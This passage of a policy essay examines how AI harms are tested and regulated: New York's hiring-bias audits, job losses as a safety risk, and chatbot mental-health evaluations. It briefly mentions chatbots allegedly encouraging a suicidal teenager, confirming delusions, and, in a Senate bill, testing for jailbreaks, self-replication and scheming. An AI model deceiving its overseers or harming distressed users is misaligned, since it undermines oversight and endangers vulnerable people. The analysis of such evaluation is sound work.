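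impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the software passes 200 of the men and 90 of the women on to an interview:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 90 | 30% | 0.60 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for each combination of sex and race. The combinations can reveal gaps that don't show up in the broader groups, but some may include very few people. In one of the department's illustrations, women as a whole have a ratio of 0.979, while Native American women have a ratio of 0.789. The tool selected seven of the 17 Native American women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to about 0.90. An auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less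 than 2% of the data, and these 17 women are under 1% of the 2,571 applicants. The summary must still give that group's size and selection rate.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can miss the disparity that matters to applicants, because employers set their own cut-off scores, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*. If 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, the published ratio is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.43.

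The impact ratio also measures a difference in outcomes without identifying its cause. Real applicants, unlike the invented teenagers in the British career experiment, differ in many ways. A ratio of 0.60 could come from biased software, a difference in relevant experience, or both.

### No ratio is too low

Federal guidelines already gave American employers a benchmark for this ratio, called the four-fifths rule. Enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the example above, the software would have had to select 120 women instead of 90 to reach 80%. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many civil rights laws at work, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but an employer with a high ratio may still have treated people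 unfairly.

Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate the ratio used in the four-fifths rule but sets no threshold for it. According to the department's FAQ, the law doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result. An employer with a ratio of 0.60 can publish it and keep using the tool. Another of the department's illustrations, for a tool that scores "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women and attaches no consequence to it. An employer with a low ratio might still be breaking federal, state or city discrimination law, and Local Law 144 preserves the right to sue and the powers of the city's Commission on Human Rights.

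The city therefore penalises a missing audit but not bad audit results. Illinois rules that took effect in January 2026 instead prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The EU's postponed rules for hiring systems will require each provider to set a pass mark.

### 391 employers and 18 reports

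In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students tried to find the audits that the law requires, as part of the study *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). The researchers selected 391 employers, mostly ones that had recently hired Cornell graduates, and trained the students to search as a job seeker would. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

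The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample also overrepresents professional jobs, and the city had been enforcing the law for only about four months.

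It is tempting to conclude that the other 373 employers were ignoring the law, but the study can't show that. Wright and colleagues give seven possible explanations for missing documents, six of which could account for a missing report. The right-hand column below applies the city's rule to each:

| Why there may be no report | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
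| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
| It posted the report somewhere hard to find | Probably, since the posting must be conspicuous |

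An outsider usually can't tell these cases apart, because coverage depends on how the employer uses the software. Suppose two companies buy the same scoring tool. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions and gives 30% each to an interview and a writing test. The other swaps the weights of the score and the interview. Only the first company needs an audit, as long as the second never uses the score to overrule other conclusions. Each company decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered.

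Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. The same figures could reflect near-universal compliance, if few employers use covered tools, or widespread evasion, if many do.

An employer with a bad result also has a reason not to publish it. A published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence for the EEOC or a rejected applicant's lawyer, and a federal lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines. The published results fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below 0.8, but in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

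### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find, and by November 2024 they had 116, in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts less than it seems to with the other study's finding that nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, because a single audit can contain many ratios. The department's template has 23, covering two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of sex and group. If each ratio independently had a nine-in-386 chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios would include at least one.

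Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Suppose the earlier example of 400 men and 300 women also included 100 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 100 were women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 90 out of 400, and their ratio would fall from 0.60 to 0.45. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 0.95. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

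The department forbids auditors to use inferred race or sex, so employers can't fill in missing demographic data by guessing. If an employer has too little data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, for which the department has set no requirements. One audit used randomly generated scores, which tend to give every group similar results no matter how biased the real tool is.

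Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Pooling makes the sample larger, but a reader often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. A tool might treat groups similarly across ten companies combined but very differently at one of them.

Under the formula, no ratio can exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could be the comparison group. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

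### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper summarises the December 2025 findings in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

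The department relied mainly on complaints and received few. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's account of the audit, reports two in two years. The Comptroller's auditors made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, and operators misrouted 75% of them. Better call handling would help only people who know they have something to report. The department's FAQ asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant is unlikely to know if the employer has illegally failed to give notice.

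The audit provides better evidence of non-compliance than the Cornell study, because the Comptroller's staff looked for defects in what companies had posted instead of counting missing reports. But the 17 problems they found were only potential ones, since nobody had ruled on them, and they may not involve 17 different companies.

The department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. The interviews and demonstrations could help most, because an inspector who sees how an employer uses a score can judge whether the law applies. DCI Consulting, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, told employers to expect stronger enforcement. The firm sells these audits, so it benefits if employers believe this.

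The city has since given the department more capacity. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner around the start of 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani increased the budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions, pricing and subscriptions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. These steps could lead to more audits, but employers still have discretion over whether the audit law covers their tools. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published their study in 2025.

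### A precise test, but not wide testing

Audits under Local Law 144 tend to follow the law's definition of bias closely. The law names sex, race and ethnicity, and nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues read covered only those categories. In 2023, the EEOC settled its first case about algorithmic hiring bias, which involved software that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit under Local Law 144 would not have to report this kind of bias, because the law, unlike China's standard, doesn't cover age.

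The audits also support part of the strengthening claim, since employers and vendors published them with explicit reference to the law. The law did not call discrimination a safety matter, so the tests came from a binding duty attached to a named harm. The law's precision did not make testing common; Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though nobody knows how many of the rest needed one. Although the department had only one harm to enforce against, it missed most of the problems that the Comptroller's auditors found.

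Defenders of the law can reply that it was meant to work through disclosure, not by banning tools. According to Wright and colleagues, the published ratios are meant to let applicants avoid biased employers and show regulators where to investigate, which pushes companies towards fairer software. This argument has some merit. The EEOC would normally need a complaint to obtain such figures, and Gerchick and colleagues could expose the audits' weaknesses only because the law made employers publish them. Wright and colleagues also think the law makes employers examine what their tools do. One employer told them it had chosen not to use its tools for jobs in New York City.

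The argument is weaker for applicants. The trained students often failed to find a report in half an hour. Consumer Reports took part in the study and concluded in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits. An applicant who found a ratio of 0.7 would not know whether the company's human recruiters did any better, because the law doesn't require employers to measure them. Federal regulators may also be losing interest. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued that enforcement based on unequal outcomes contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. City officials and private plaintiffs could still use the audit figures.

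Wright and colleagues propose defining covered tools by their purpose. Any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would need an audit, no matter how much weight the employer says it gives the result. Employers would file their audit reports in one public repository, so an inspector who found such a tool in use with no report on file would know that the employer had broken the law.

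## Job losses as a safety risk

New York's auditors can measure hiring bias because an employer's records show whom it selected. Nobody has a comparable record of the jobs that a new AI model will eliminate, since employers make those decisions after its release. Several documents nevertheless put job losses in the same class as cyberattacks or loss of control:

| Document | Where job losses appear | Did a test follow? |
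|---|---|---|
| British discussion paper, 2023 | "Societal harms" | No; AISI leaves aside diffuse economic effects |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | "Derivative" risks to society | No; the national exam doesn't cover them |
| US Risk Evaluation Act, introduced 2025 | "Adverse AI incident" | No; the bill is not law |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | "Systemic risks" | No; it reviews existing research |

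Biden's 2023 executive order treated support for workers separately from safety. It asked the president's economic advisers for a report on jobs rather than asking developers for a test.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the Bletchley summit, and more than 100 experts contributed to its second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). This edition covers only "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities", so it omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. It keeps labour-market impacts as one of two systemic risks, alongside harm to human autonomy, such as the loss of skills that people stop practising.

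This choice is easier to defend than it looks, because a more capable model can take over more of a person's work, while an old, weak model can stereotype people as badly as a new one. The EU Code also focuses on risks specific to frontier models, but its mandatory list leaves out economic harm.

Bengio and colleagues present mixed evidence on jobs. By one estimate, AI could perform or assist with tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies. But national studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and total employment. Other research found that since late 2022, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen among younger Americans but held steady or grown among older workers.

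The review makes no policy recommendations, so its classification doesn't require anyone to test anything. None of the twelve company safety frameworks that Bengio and colleagues tabulate covers job losses, though two (Nvidia's and Cohere's) cover discrimination.

### The Risk Evaluation Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, is the only one of the four documents that would create a testing programme. Its definition of an adverse AI incident includes loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

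Read literally, the "and" requires an incident to erode all three, so a collapse in clerical work that left civil liberties intact would not count. The senators probably meant "or", because a later clause mentions labour markets and civil liberties separately.

Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and estimate how likely each is to cause an adverse incident. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The ban would apply only to developers that refused, so one whose model did badly in the tests would receive a formal report on the risks but could still release the model.

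Most of the testing provisions are poorly suited to measuring effects on employment. They call for teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers to try to jailbreak the models. The results that the department must analyse include weapons potential, self-replication and scheming (deceiving the people in charge), but jobs aren't mentioned. Yet within 360 days the department would have to give Congress "comprehensive evaluations" of whether the tested systems could threaten competition, "including in labor markets". The bill provides no method for forecasting employment from the results of jailbreak tests.

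The bill has not advanced since 29 September 2025, when the senators introduced it and it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to wtfvote.us' tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### How rarely policies cover the subject

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping the AI governance landscape* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much attention this kind of harm gets. The researchers took about 1,000 laws, bills, standards and other documents from CSET's AGORA archive and had a language model score each one from 1 to 3 on how fully it covered each of 24 kinds of risk. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which reuses the scores, reports that good coverage required clear, specific references and several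 sentences of description.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that "economic and cultural devaluation" was among the five risks that the fewest documents covered. The other four were AI welfare, risks from interactions between AI agents, concentration of power, and environmental harm. Security weaknesses, privacy, and transparency were among the most covered.

The ranking is only a rough guide. Most of the documents are American and federal, and many are proposals that never became law. According to CSET, the researchers in the pilot study chose their method by comparing five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents. They also found that the model tended to mark topics as covered when they weren't. That error would raise the counts, so it can't easily explain a low one.

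The MIT taxonomy covers the automation of jobs in a separate entry on rising inequality and worse employment, which is not in the bottom five. "Devaluation" is closer to the worry that AI makes human skill and creativity worth less. AGORA also includes only documents that deal directly with AI, so it leaves out ordinary laws on redundancy or unemployment benefit. The low count is therefore weak evidence that governments neglect job losses, since they may deal with them in labour law.

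### Why a model test can't count lost jobs

Suppose a translation agency employs 100 people, and a new model raises each person's output by 25%. (Most experiments in real workplaces find gains of 15% to 30%, according to Bengio and colleagues.) The agency can handle the same orders with 80 people. If it cuts its prices and orders rise by 25%, it still needs 100, and if orders rise by 50%, it needs 120. The model would get the same score on a translation test in all three cases.

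The effect on jobs also depends on which tasks the model takes over. Bengio and colleagues cite research that separates a job's expert tasks from its novice ones. Automating the expert tasks lets more people do what remains, so employment in that job tends to grow while wages fall. Automating the novice tasks makes the job more skilled, and wages rise but fewer people have the job. Two models that each automate a third of an occupation's tasks could therefore have opposite effects on employment.

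The employer then decides what to do with the time saved. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its model Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, though these companies are Anthropic's customers and may not be typical. Still, a company that stops recruiting graduates has cut jobs without dismissing anyone, and no test of the model would have revealed which companies would do so.

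Bengio and colleagues conclude that benchmarks of real work may not reliably predict effects on employment or wages, but can indicate which occupations are most likely to be affected.

### GDPval, a test of work tasks

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of this kind. It covers 44 occupations, including social workers and film editors, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. To choose them, OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP and picked the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each.

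Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert seven hours. For a subset of 220 tasks, another expert in the same occupation compares the model's work with a human professional's, without being told which is which. The headline score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Grading takes over an hour per comparison and is partly subjective, since two human graders agreed only 71% of the time.

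Scores have risen fast. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest in the 2025 paper, at 47.6%. In April 2026, OpenAI reported these results alongside its launch of GPT-5.5:

| Model | Wins or ties against human experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced its later model GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

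GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on tasks that come with full instructions and all the necessary files, and that the model completes in one go, so the score doesn't mean it could do 84.9% of anybody's job. Patwardhan and colleagues left out manual labour, work that depends on talking to other people, and work that needs a lot of unwritten knowledge. They also found that models did worse when given less context. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

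OpenAI publishes GDPval scores alongside coding and mathematics scores, where higher is better. To use the benchmark as a limit on release, someone would have to choose a score above which a model was too capable at work to be sold. High scores on hacking benchmarks also indicate both usefulness and danger, but a developer can at least try to block criminal requests and allow the rest. A filter could not separate harmful from harmless requests for work, because an accountant trying to save an afternoon and a firm replacing its accountant would ask for the same spreadsheet.

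Job losses would probably also fail OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk in its safety framework, which require a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable.

### The Economic Index, a record of use

Anthropic's Economic Index is based on how people already use Claude. According to the January report (Anthropic, 2026), Claude answers set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as how complex the task was, how much autonomy the user allowed, and whether the task was for work, study or personal use. Anthropic also matches conversations to the tasks of particular occupations.

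A later edition used one million conversations from February 2026. The Decoder reports that coding was the most common use, at 35%. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude's website and apps, down from 24% three months earlier, so use was spreading to other kinds of work.

In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced its occasional seven-day samples with continuous sampling and linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 users. More than a third expected AI to be capable of most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. People early in their careers worried most about losing their jobs. Those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, which might reflect their real experience or a tendency for optimistic people to delegate more. The sample is far from representative, since about 30% of respondents worked in computing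 and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

The Anthropic Economic Index can't detect job losses from Claude transcripts. If Claude drafts a contract, the transcript looks much the same whether a paralegal has saved an hour or the firm no longer employs a paralegal. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't conclusively identify its users' occupations. Because the index depends on people using a model, most of the evidence is collected after the decision to release it.

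Neither project supports the strengthening claim. OpenAI and Anthropic present them as research on the economy, and no safety document required either one.

### Who should collect the data

The best argument for calling job losses a safety risk is that it could justify requiring AI developers to share data that nobody else has. Most studies of AI and employment rely on estimates of which jobs AI could affect, because there is little data on its actual use by occupation. Developers have some of this data, and Anthropic voluntarily publishes a selection, but only for its own products and in categories it chooses. A safety law could require every large developer to report comparable figures, as California does for critical incidents. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill similarly aims to give Congress "empirical data" before it regulates.

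The opposing argument is that labour ministries and statistics offices should do this work, and that the safety label only adds an item on which no evaluator can pass or fail a model. Albergotti similarly objects to giving one agency every task from bioweapons to retraining. The Energy Department runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories, so it is a sensible place for classified tests of weapons knowledge, but it has no comparable experience with employment surveys.

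Recent efforts to collect better data mostly support this second view. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes two senators, one from each party, pushing for more information about AI and work. In New York, the chair of the Assembly's labour committee and union leaders campaigned for a law that would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce. The governor had not signed it by late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Three states already require employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). These efforts treat AI's effect on jobs as an employment issue, and the state measures seek information from employers, who know why a job disappeared.

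Employers' answers have faults too. Giella cites a count by the firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, in which companies blamed AI for 142,393 American job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. A company may blame AI when the real cause is falling sales, or avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. Layoff figures also leave out the slowdown in hiring that Anthropic's interviewers heard about. A statistics office could detect that slowdown by regularly surveying both employers and households. It would learn more if AI developers had to supply usage figures by occupation.

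The second view is therefore more convincing on who should measure job losses, but the first is right that developers hold part of the evidence. A law could require developers to hand it over without classing job losses as a safety risk. Officials could also enforce this law, because they can check whether a company has filed its figures without deciding how many job losses a model is allowed to cause.

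## Chatbots, mental health and children

A chatbot's effect on a distressed user is easier to test than its effect on employment, because any harm comes through replies that a tester can read. In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot and for mental-health emergencies, such as psychosis, to its routine safety testing. Psychosis is serious by any standard, but counting emotional reliance as a safety harm is a clear example of what Fearnley and Habli call vertical creep, the spread of a harm concept to milder cases.

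### From research topic to routine test

OpenAI had raised the issue of emotional reliance 14 months earlier, in its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.) The card noted that some early users spoke to the model as if they had a bond with it. OpenAI listed emotional reliance under societal impacts and promised to study it further, but did not score it.

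In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published that further study, which included a four-week trial with 981 people. The heaviest users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation but not the amount of use, so the trial can't show whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people use chatbots more.

By then a Florida mother had sued the companion-chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, brought a similar suit against OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him for months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help, as Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*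 reports.

Officials acted within weeks of each other:

- On 25 August, 44 attorneys general (the states' chief legal officers) warned a dozen AI companies and products, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to stop harming children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025).
- On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm, especially to children, before and after release. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI were among them.
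- On 13 October California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots.

Two weeks later, OpenAI added emotional reliance and "non-suicidal mental health emergencies" to the baseline tests for its future models (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). The tests already covered suicide and self-harm.

### How the tests work

OpenAI first writes a guide for each subject that describes the signs of a sensitive conversation and the replies it does and doesn't want. The guide on emotional reliance distinguishes ordinary enjoyment of the chatbot from an exclusive attachment that interferes with a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. If a user says they prefer talking to AI, the model should be friendly but encourage contact with other people. If a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts, the model should acknowledge the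 fear and say plainly that no aircraft can do that. An answer is undesired if it doesn't follow the guide, for example by confirming the delusion.

The test has more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject. The model replies, and another language model checks the reply against OpenAI's policy. The score is the share of replies that don't break the policy, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

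OpenAI also consulted more than 170 clinicians. Some wrote ideal replies, while psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies from the new model and older ones. The results, with OpenAI's estimates of how often such conversations occur, were as follows:

| Subject | Users affected in a week | Score, August 2025 model | Score, October 2025 model | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, by clinicians' ratings |
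|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people and 0.07% about 560,000. Some people appear in more than one row.

These estimates are fragile because the conversations are rare. OpenAI put possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million. A detector that catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. This is one reason OpenAI also tests models on conversations chosen for their difficulty.

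### What a score of 97% means

The jump from 50% to 97% partly reflects how OpenAI chose the conversations. It built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older model was bound to score poorly. Such tests are useful for checking whether a developer has fixed known faults, but they tend to miss faults that only the new model has. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

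The clinicians saw a smaller improvement. On the automated test, undesired answers about psychosis and mania fell from 73% to about 8%, a drop of roughly nine-tenths, while the clinicians found 39% fewer. The clinicians were comparing the new model with GPT-4o rather than the August version of GPT-5, so the two figures can both be right. But the clinicians' figure is a better guide to how a professional would judge the change.

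Clinicians also disagreed with one another about whether an answer was desirable. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. How much better that is than chance depends on what share of answers they approved, which OpenAI doesn't report. Two raters who each approved half the answers at random would agree 50% of the time. If they each approved 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and 71% would be hardly better than chance. A score of 97% therefore means that an automated grader found few breaches of OpenAI's own policy, not that nearly every clinician would approve of nearly every answer.

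The programmer Simon Willison objected that, for the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI published almost nothing about the contents of the tests beyond category names (Willison, 2025). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, complains that the mental-health tests in a later card only check whether the model violated the policy. There are good reasons to keep some self-harm prompts private, but outsiders can't judge a policy test without seeing the policy's finer distinctions and at least a sample of the cases.

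### The tests in 2026

OpenAI has kept the new tests and made them harder. Since March 2026, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes, another model has played a distressed user and adapted to each reply, so the conversation can go wrong in ways that a fixed script would not allow. The grader now checks every reply instead of only the last one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for an August update, gives these scores:

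| Subject | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June version) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

Scores from different cards are not comparable. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.1% for self-harm in its own card in March but 81.6% in the August card. OpenAI says its tests, its graders and the models themselves change between cards.

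The scores are also based on replies rather than people. If each reply had an independent 3.3% chance of breaking the policy, about half of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one bad reply. At 9.9%, nearly nine in ten would. Bad replies probably cluster in a few conversations, so the real shares should be lower, but OpenAI doesn't publish those figures.

The August card was the first to include separate tests for users under 18. The six categories are self-harm, eating disorders, emotional reliance, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on eating disorders, at 80.8%. The June version of GPT-5.5 Instant had scored 63.5%, but OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences between the models. If a gap of 17 points isn't significant, the test probably contains few conversations. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System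 Card* (2026) reported better results than GPT-5.6 Sol's in all six categories and on the three tests with simulated users.

Anthropic runs comparable tests. To test responses about suicide and self-harm, it writes requests that show clear risk, harmless requests such as questions about prevention research, and ambiguous requests such as fiction. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of the clear-risk requests and refused 0.075% of the harmless ones. As in China's exam, the harmless requests are included to check whether the chatbot refuses too much. One of Anthropic's 2026 cards has separate sections on child safety, self-harm and disordered eating.

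Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its earlier models. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its own site, claude.ai. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. A company that builds a companion app on the same model writes its own system prompt, so Anthropic's change would not protect that app's users. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported results on user wellbeing and child safety comparable to those of the previous Opus model.

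Neither company publishes a pass mark for these tests. OpenAI refers to a "safety bar" without giving a number, and it has released several models that did worse than their predecessors. GPT-5.1 Instant scored slightly lower on mental health and emotional reliance, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). GPT-5.3 Instant did worse on self-harm, and so did the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, by a statistically significant margin.

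OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol because it had seen no increase in bad replies when it tried the model on live users. Such a test can miss a real increase when bad replies are rare. If one in 5,000 of the old model's replies is bad and OpenAI compares 100,000 replies from each model, it should expect 20 bad replies from the old model and 28 from one that is 40% worse. Chance could easily produce or hide a gap that small. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.1 card that its live measurements had wide margins of error.

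### Harm that builds up over months

Some of the harm in the lawsuits may not be visible in any one conversation. If a chatbot tells a lonely teenager every night for six months that it enjoys their company, while the teenager stops seeing friends, the result may be the dependence that the test is meant to prevent, even though each reply is acceptable on its own and would pass. The career bias that Britain's institute found also did not show in any single answer.

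OpenAI has answered this objection in several ways. Its 2025 tests already included very long conversations, some seeded with earlier models' bad replies to see whether the new model would recover. It reported over 95% reliability on one set of these conversations. In 2026 it went further by using simulated users, which let a conversation develop. Both methods can catch safeguards that weaken after many messages, but tests with simulated users can't show whether a real person loses friends.

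Another method uses real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI had the new model rewrite the final reply in past ChatGPT conversations, and used the results to forecast that replies breaking its mental-health policy would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02% (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). This partly addresses an objection in *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) that simulated test sets are small and that it is unclear how closely they match the way people really talk. That study used 20,000 real conversations instead, though several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which sells a mental-health chatbot. But because OpenAI replaces only the last reply, its forecast can't show how users would have fared if they had talked to the new model from the start.

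The most direct way to recognise risk that emerges over time is to let the system carry information from one conversation to the next. OpenAI has built short "safety summaries" that do this for signs of self-harm or harm to others, and GPT-6 Astra's card reports tests, with and without such signals, in which no single message reveals the danger. When it described the summaries, OpenAI called recognising such risk "a difficult, long-term challenge". The summaries don't yet cover emotional reliance, the slowest of these harms to develop.

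None of these methods measures how using a chatbot affects a person. That would require a study that follows users for months, asks about their sleep, friendships and mood, and compares them with similar people who used a different chatbot or none. The 2025 trial with MIT came closest, but it lasted four weeks, which is short for a harm that the Raine family says took months. A developer that updates its models every few weeks also can't wait six months for results before each release. Developers could realistically test replies before release, study users continuously afterwards, and use the findings to correct the tests.

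### What the laws require

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which may well include general assistants such as ChatGPT. Its duties mostly concern disclosure and prevention:

| Type of duty | What SB 243 requires |
|---|---|
| Disclose | Tell users that the chatbot is AI if they might reasonably think it human; remind known minors of this, and to take a break, at least every three hours; publish the suicide-prevention protocol |
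| Prevent | Maintain a protocol against producing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services; take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images for minors |
| Report | From July 2027, tell the state each year how many crisis referrals the chatbot made, and describe the protocols |
| Test before release | Nothing |

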